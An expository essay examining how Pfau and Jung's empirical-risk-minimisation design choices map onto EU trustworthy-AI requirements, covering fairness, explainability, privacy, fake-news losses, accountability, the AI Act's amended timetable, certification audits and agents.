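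- **LIME** fits a simple model to the predictions for cases close to the applicant's. Here it would recover the weights 0.5 for income and −1 for debts.
- **SHAP** divides the difference from a typical prediction among the features, by measuring how the output changes when each feature is included or left out in all possible combinations. If the average applicant has an income of 36, debts of 4 and thus a score of 14, income contributes −3 and debts −4.
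- **A counterfactual explanation** describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With debts of 5 instead of 8, or an income of 36 instead of 30, the bank would have approved the loan.

Pfau and Jung warn that people may find the output of LIME and SHAP hard to understand. Counterfactuals are easier to act on, but there are usually many, and someone has to choose which to present. An applicant can't act on a counterfactual that requires being ten years younger, though it can serve as evidence of discrimination.

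The Court of Justice of the EU considered a similar refusal in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria ran an automated credit check on her. The Court held that the GDPR entitles the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet actually applied to her data. Telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result may be enough, but handing over a complex formula is not. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

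Pfau and Jung point out that counterfactuals fit this standard well. A low E does not meet it, because the number does not show how the company used the customer's data. Their scheme can still include reasons, since a model can output an explanation with its prediction. For instance, a model that rates "The lecture was bad" as negative can highlight the word "bad". Pfau and Jung expect developers to need several methods, depending on the situation.

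### Equal treatment and equal error

Pfau and Jung define fairness for individuals and for groups. Individual fairness means that a model makes the same prediction for sufficiently similar people, where the measure of similarity ignores sensitive attributes such as religion or gender. The choice of sensitive attributes depends on the application. Religion might be sensitive on a job platform but a useful feature in a meal-planning app.

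Taken literally, this definition requires the same prediction for everyone connected by a chain of similar people, just as strict robustness did. Pfau and Jung therefore suggest restricting the model to rules whose predictions for two people differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. They note that the main difficulty is finding a suitable distance. An employer who counts years of unbroken employment will find a woman returning from parental leave less similar to her colleagues than an employer who counts total experience would. The formula works with either distance, so the choice between them has to be made on other grounds.

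Group fairness means that the average loss is the same in each group. Suppose a model makes errors for 10% of a group of 90 people and 40% of a group of 10. The average over all 100 people is 13%, which hides the gap between the groups. If both groups count equally, the average is 25%. Group fairness requires closing the gap of 30 percentage points, but raising the first group's error rate to 40% would also do this, without helping anyone.

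Equal loss does not imply equal outcomes either. If 60% of one group and 30% of another repay their loans, a perfect predictor makes no errors in either group but approves the first at twice the rate of the second. Two groups can also have equal error rates but different kinds of error, for example if all the errors in one group are wrongful refusals and all those in the other are wrongful approvals.

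### Training for fairness

An engineer can add a penalty of β times the gap between the groups' error rates. In the example, the total for the original model is 0.13 + 0.3β. An alternative with 20% errors in both groups has a total of 0.20, which is lower once β exceeds about 0.23. If the only alternative is the model with 40% errors in both groups, that model has the lower total once β exceeds 0.9. A moderate penalty thus avoids making everyone worse off, but a very large one does not.

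Sample weights make errors in the smaller group count more. If each of the 10 people has nine times the weight of each of the 90, both groups count equally. The original model then has a weighted error of 25%, so training would result in the alternative with 20% in both groups instead, and never in the one with 40%. But training would also result in the original model rather than one with 30% in both groups, so the gap between the groups can remain.

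Pfau and Jung suggest collecting representative samples and adding copies with the sensitive attribute swapped. In a credit dataset, each person's record would appear twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, with the same credit score and all other features unchanged. Suppose a linear rule is trained on this data with squared error. Gender is coded as s = 1 or −1, and a is its weight. If the rule without gender misses a label by r, the two copies have errors of r − a and r + a, and their average squared error is r² + a². Training therefore sets a to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the gender column.

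The other features may still reveal gender. Suppose past credit limits were 10 for each of 100 men and 8 for each of 100 women, and that 90 of the women and 10 of the men work part-time. A model that uses only part-time status predicts 8.2 for part-time workers and 9.8 for everyone else. The average prediction is 9.64 for men and 8.36 for women, so 64% of the original gap remains. Pfau and Jung propose altering all features that mainly reflect a person's ethnicity or race, and the private feature maps described earlier could remove linear traces. But part-time work also affects income, and a lender may have a legitimate reason to consider it.

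### What a court has to decide

Whether such a reason is good enough is a legal question. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU non-discrimination law does not translate into a fixed formula. In a case of indirect discrimination, a court asks whether an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and whether it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Judges decide case by case which groups to compare and how large a disparity has to be. Wachter and her co-authors propose a statistic, conditional demographic disparity, as evidence for courts and developers rather than a verdict.

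The 30-percentage-point gap in the example would be evidence of this kind. Pfau and Jung accept the division of labour, since they leave the balancing of rights to legal experts working with AI experts. Equal error rates also do not measure accessibility or the involvement of those affected, the other parts of the fairness requirement.

### Measuring gaps takes sensitive data

To calculate the gap between two groups, or to weight their errors, an engineer has to know who belongs to which group. This conflicts with the privacy requirement. The GDPR especially restricts the use of data on ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

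Differential privacy makes small groups harder to check. Suppose the engineer wants to publish the error rate of the group of 10 with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. One more error changes the rate by 10 percentage points, so the formula in Jung's textbook gives noise with a standard deviation of about 97 points, far more than the gap of 30 points. For the group of 90, the standard deviation is about 11 points. A group would need roughly 970 members for the standard deviation to fall to one point.

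## Human agency, society and accountability: what design choices leave out

Two hospitals could run the same diagnostic model, trained on the same data with the same loss function. In one, doctors can overrule the model and patients can ask for a review, while in the other nobody checks it. The first hospital comes much closer to meeting the EU requirements on human oversight and accountability, but any measure based only on the data, model and loss would be the same for both. Pfau and Jung nevertheless propose design choices for human agency and, more briefly, for society and accountability.

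### Keeping psychology out of the labels

For recommender systems, Pfau and Jung rule out labels that describe a user's mental or psychological characteristics, and loss functions that could train a model to predict them. In the textbook, Jung gives susceptibility to propaganda as an example of what such a model might predict. Pfau and Jung want to limit micro-targeting, in which a platform tailors content to individual users. Micro-targeting can help people find what they are looking for, but it can also encourage addictive use or manipulate emotions.

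A model can exploit a trait that never appears as a label. For example, an app might predict only whether a user will click on a gambling advert, using the time of day as a feature. If a user clicks on 2% of these adverts in the afternoon and 20% after midnight, the app will learn to show the adverts after midnight. Pfau and Jung recognise that behaviour can reveal mental states, and suggest a penalty that pushes the model towards the same predictions whatever state a user is in. But an engineer needs some record of users' mental states to compute this penalty, and the first rule was meant to keep out that kind of data.

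Outside recommender systems, the rule on labels would be too broad because it would exclude a clinic's screening tool for depression. The AI Act instead restricts systems by how they are used, banning those that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Simple models, plain losses and fresh data

To make oversight easier, Pfau and Jung recommend shallow decision trees and linear models with few features. They call a model simple if a non-expert can understand to some degree how the features relate to the prediction. Jung knows of no widely accepted definition of a simple model.

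They also recommend a loss function that users can understand. The 0/1 loss counts mistakes, so an average of 0.12 means 12 wrong predictions in 100. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y·h(x))) for labels y of 1 or −1, also depends on how confident the prediction is. For y = 1, it is 0.13 if h(x) = 2 and 2.13 if h(x) = −2. An average of 0.3 would mean little to most users. But the usual training methods cannot work with the 0/1 loss, because a tiny change in the weights rarely changes any prediction, so the loss usually stays the same and can't guide how to adjust them. Engineers therefore tend to train with the logistic loss and report the number of mistakes, which helps the person overseeing the model but doesn't change the model itself.

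The last proposal is continuous validation, in which engineers keep computing the validation error on recent data and retrain the model if necessary. Training once is enough only while new data resemble the old, and Jung mentions social networks as a case where they do not, because the members and their behaviour keep changing. An increase in the error from 5% to 9% would show that something has changed, but somebody also needs the time to look at the figure and the authority to switch the system off. The HLEG guidelines describe several levels of oversight, from intervening in every decision to deciding whether to use the system at all, and an organisation has to grant these powers to particular people.

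### A very large loss for fake news

The boldest proposal concerns content. Pfau and Jung suggest a very large loss for any prediction that results in presenting fake news to a user. In the simplest version, presenting a genuine story lowers the loss by 1, presenting a fake one raises it by C, and withholding a story changes nothing. If a story is fake with probability p, presenting it pays off only if 1 − p is greater than pC, which means

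p < 1/(1 + C)

With C = 99, the model withholds every story with more than a 1% chance of being fake, and with C = 999 the limit drops to 0.1%. A larger C therefore also keeps out more genuine news, and a model that presents nothing never incurs the penalty. Whoever sets C decides how much genuine reporting to give up for each fake story avoided.

Somebody also has to decide which stories in the training data are fake. If 20 of 1,000 stories are fake, and fact-checkers catch 18 of them but also flag 5% of the 980 genuine stories, then 49 of the 67 flagged stories are genuine. Raising C makes the model avoid those 49 genuine stories more strictly and does nothing about the two fakes that the checkers missed.

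Satire, disputed claims and reports that nobody can yet confirm are harder still to classify, because careful checkers may disagree about them. A platform, a panel of journalists and a government ministry would probably classify them differently, with different consequences for freedom of expression. An engineer can build any of these classifications into the loss function, so choosing between them requires some other reason.

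Legislators sometimes draw such a line themselves. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. According to a recital, the ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people but not, for instance, cartoonish ones. Even this definition does not translate into a penalty on the image alone, because whether a picture is lawful can depend on consent, which is not visible in the picture.

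### Polarisation, energy and water

On societal well-being, Pfau and Jung warn that personalised content selection can increase polarisation and, in extreme cases, lead to social unrest. They do not propose a loss function to counter polarisation. One difficulty is that ERM averages over individual predictions, whereas polarisation concerns relations between groups.

For example, 100 users might prefer newspaper A and another 100 newspaper B. Each user clicks on 60% of the articles they see from their favourite and 50% of those from the other. If everyone sees only their favourite, users ignore 40% of the articles. With an even mix they ignore 45%, so a model trained on clicks will separate the groups completely. An engineer could add a penalty to the share of ignored articles, equal to γ times the difference between the groups' shares of articles from A. This difference is 1 under separation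 and 0 under the mix, so the mix has the lower total once γ exceeds 0.05. Whether mixed reading would reduce polarisation is a question for social scientists and cannot be answered from click data.

Energy and water use are easier to measure. Pfau and Jung want engineers to minimise both, and note that consumption depends on how they collect data as well as on training. For federated learning, Jung adds the energy used for communication. His chapter on network design describes a relevant trade-off in terms of the computing required. Adding links means more messages per round of training but usually fewer rounds. A ring of 100 devices has 100 links, while a network that connects every pair has 4,950, so the full network saves messages only if it needs less than about a fiftieth of the rounds the ring needs.

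A calculation like this can guide design, but it does not determine where the electricity comes from or how much people use the system. If an engineer halves the energy per prediction and people then request three times as many predictions, total consumption rises by 50%.

### Accountability without a formula

The proposals for accountability hardly involve ERM. Pfau and Jung expect organisations to document and justify their design choices, including trade-offs such as the one between explainability and accuracy. Organisations should also report data breaches and make redress possible. Independent auditors should review systems periodically, and outside "red teams" should search them for vulnerabilities and biases. In the preprint, Pfau and Jung connect accountability with the rights to justice and remedy.

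The journal article's sections on society and accountability have no subsections and specify neither a penalty nor a restriction on the model. The textbook chapter does not cover accountability. The three subsections on human agency do describe penalties, but only in words, whereas those on robustness and privacy contain precise results.

### Rights, remedies and red lines

A critic could argue that these gaps follow from the nature of the requirements, which concern institutions, rights and remedies. The HLEG guidelines support this view, since they list technical methods such as testing and explanation alongside regulation, codes of conduct, standards, certification, governance, education, dialogue with stakeholders and diverse design teams.

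The guidelines also provide for conflicts between requirements. Developers should document the trade-offs they make, and someone must be accountable for them. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not go ahead in that form. ERM has no such step. It always selects the best available rule, even if that rule is bad, so people have to decide separately whether it is good enough to use.

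Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the HLEG, thought the guidelines were too weak. Writing in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, he called them lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, and accused industry of "ethics washing". He and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the retailer Zalando, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. According to Metzinger, industry representatives and others in the group insisted on removing the term "red lines", and the final text refers only to critical concerns. He still considered the guidelines the best available anywhere.

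His red lines differ in kind from Jung's penalties, because a large enough gain in accuracy can outweigh any finite penalty. Removing rules from the model is stricter than penalizing them, but it does not control how people use the rules that remain. The same face recognition model could open an office door or help a weapon find its target. If the guidelines are deliberately vague, an engineer who turns a requirement into a formula settles a question that the expert group left open.

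### "Only one pillar"

In the journal version, Pfau and Jung concede much of this. Besides leaving the balancing of rights to legal experts, they call technical design "only one pillar" of trustworthy AI and ask for organisational, contractual and educational measures. They also warn that malicious actors may repurpose simple models in ways that are hard to foresee during design, so developers also need usage controls and broader assessments. For instance, a transparent two-feature rule that helps a clinic find patients who need a check-up could help an insurer avoid the same people. The corresponding sections of the preprint contain neither point.

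The journal article's introduction has a more ambitious aim, to show that "Trustworthy AI can be engineered by rigorously designing ERM components", and it includes accountability among the values this design should serve. The same paragraph also calls for teams with lawyers and ethicists. The more modest position fits the rest of the article better, since its section on accountability is about what organisations and auditors should do.

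### From guidelines to law

Recital 27, in the AI Act's explanatory preamble, restates the HLEG's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Under the recital, developers should translate these principles, when possible, into the design and use of AI models, which is close to Jung's aim. The principles are also meant to be a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

Several requirements reappear as binding duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and technical documentation, and ensure accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. A simple model helps people understand the system's limits, but to meet the other requirements,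 the provider has to build suitable controls and the deployer has to appoint competent people with the authority to use them.

The Act regulates environmental effects more lightly, relying mainly on voluntary codes, though providers of general-purpose models must document energy consumption. It now bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's two examples, but does not cover the other, military systems.

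The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but the amendment of July 2026 postponed them. The timetable is now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring and harmful manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties for chatbots and generated content |
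| 2 December 2026 | New bans on generating intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are meant to turn the general duties into specifications. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes more cosmetic than real. He concludes that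 the EU has only gained time.

Some changes do affect accountability and fairness. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can now obtain, through the market surveillance authorities, any documentation under the Act that they need for their work. But providers of high-risk systems do not have to produce the technical documentation until the postponed duties begin. The European Union also now lets deployers use sensitive data for bias checks, and allows this use for AI systems that are not high-risk, under the same conditions. This eases the legal side of the conflict between privacy and fairness.

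### Checklists and certificates

The HLEG's checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), covers much of what ERM leaves out. Its questions include whether the people overseeing a system have had specific training, whether there is a stop button, and whether the team has considered setting up an ethics review board. But the team assesses itself, and there is no pass mark. A team can report that it has tested for bias without stating how large a gap it found. Jung's measures could make such answers more precise.

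In certification, an outside examiner checks the system. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit catalogue that the testing company TÜV Austria has been developing with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. The catalogue covers secure software development, functional requirements, and ethics and data privacy. The functional requirements are a statistical definition of the domain in which the system will work, a minimum performance that depends on the risk, and a test on independent samples from that domain.

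If the highest acceptable error rate is 5%, for example, 59 correct predictions out of 59 are enough to show with 95% confidence that the system meets it. A system with a higher error rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048. For a maximum error rate of 0.1%, the test needs 2,995 samples without an error.

The test works the same way whatever loss function the developers used. It can also expose problems that a low validation error hides. In their audits, Schweighofer and colleagues found data leakage, poorly defined domains, neglected biases and missing checks for changes in the data. Many of these researchers work for TÜV Austria or its partners, so this account of the scheme comes from the people who developed it. Somebody still has to decide which error rate is acceptable for a given risk.

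### Models that act after training

Defining a domain in advance is especially hard for language models and for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. The first stage of training a language model fits ERM well. The features are the text so far, the label is the next word or part of a word, and the loss is large when the model gives that label a low probability.

Later stages fit less neatly. When developers train an agent through rewards, they look for parameters w that maximise

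E[R(τ)], averaged over the sequences of actions τ that the agent produces with parameters w

ERM compares rules on a fixed training set, but in reinforcement learning every change in w also changes the situations the agent encounters. Developers can still add penalties to the reward, but without a fixed dataset they can't work out an equivalent change to the data, as they could in ridge regression.

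A small error rate per step can also add up. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its steps, independently of earlier ones, the probability of at least one such mistake in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The damage from a mistake depends on the agent's access to files, accounts or machines. Deployers often grant this access after training, and it is not part of the data, the model or the loss.

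For the 2026 amendment's new ban on intimate images, the European Union lists possible safeguards for generative systems, many of which fall outside training. Data cleaning and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests, are choices of data and loss. Most of the others operate once the model is in use: controls on prompts and outputs, filters, usage restrictions, detection of abuse, and procedures for acting on reports. A filter may be a classifier trained by ERM, so Jung's criteria can apply to it, but people still have to handle the reports.

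The amendment is less specific about agents. An annex lists the types of AI for which certifying bodies can seek approval, and puts "Agentic AI" in a catch-all category of emerging technologies. The annex determines which bodies may assess agents but does not describe how to test them.
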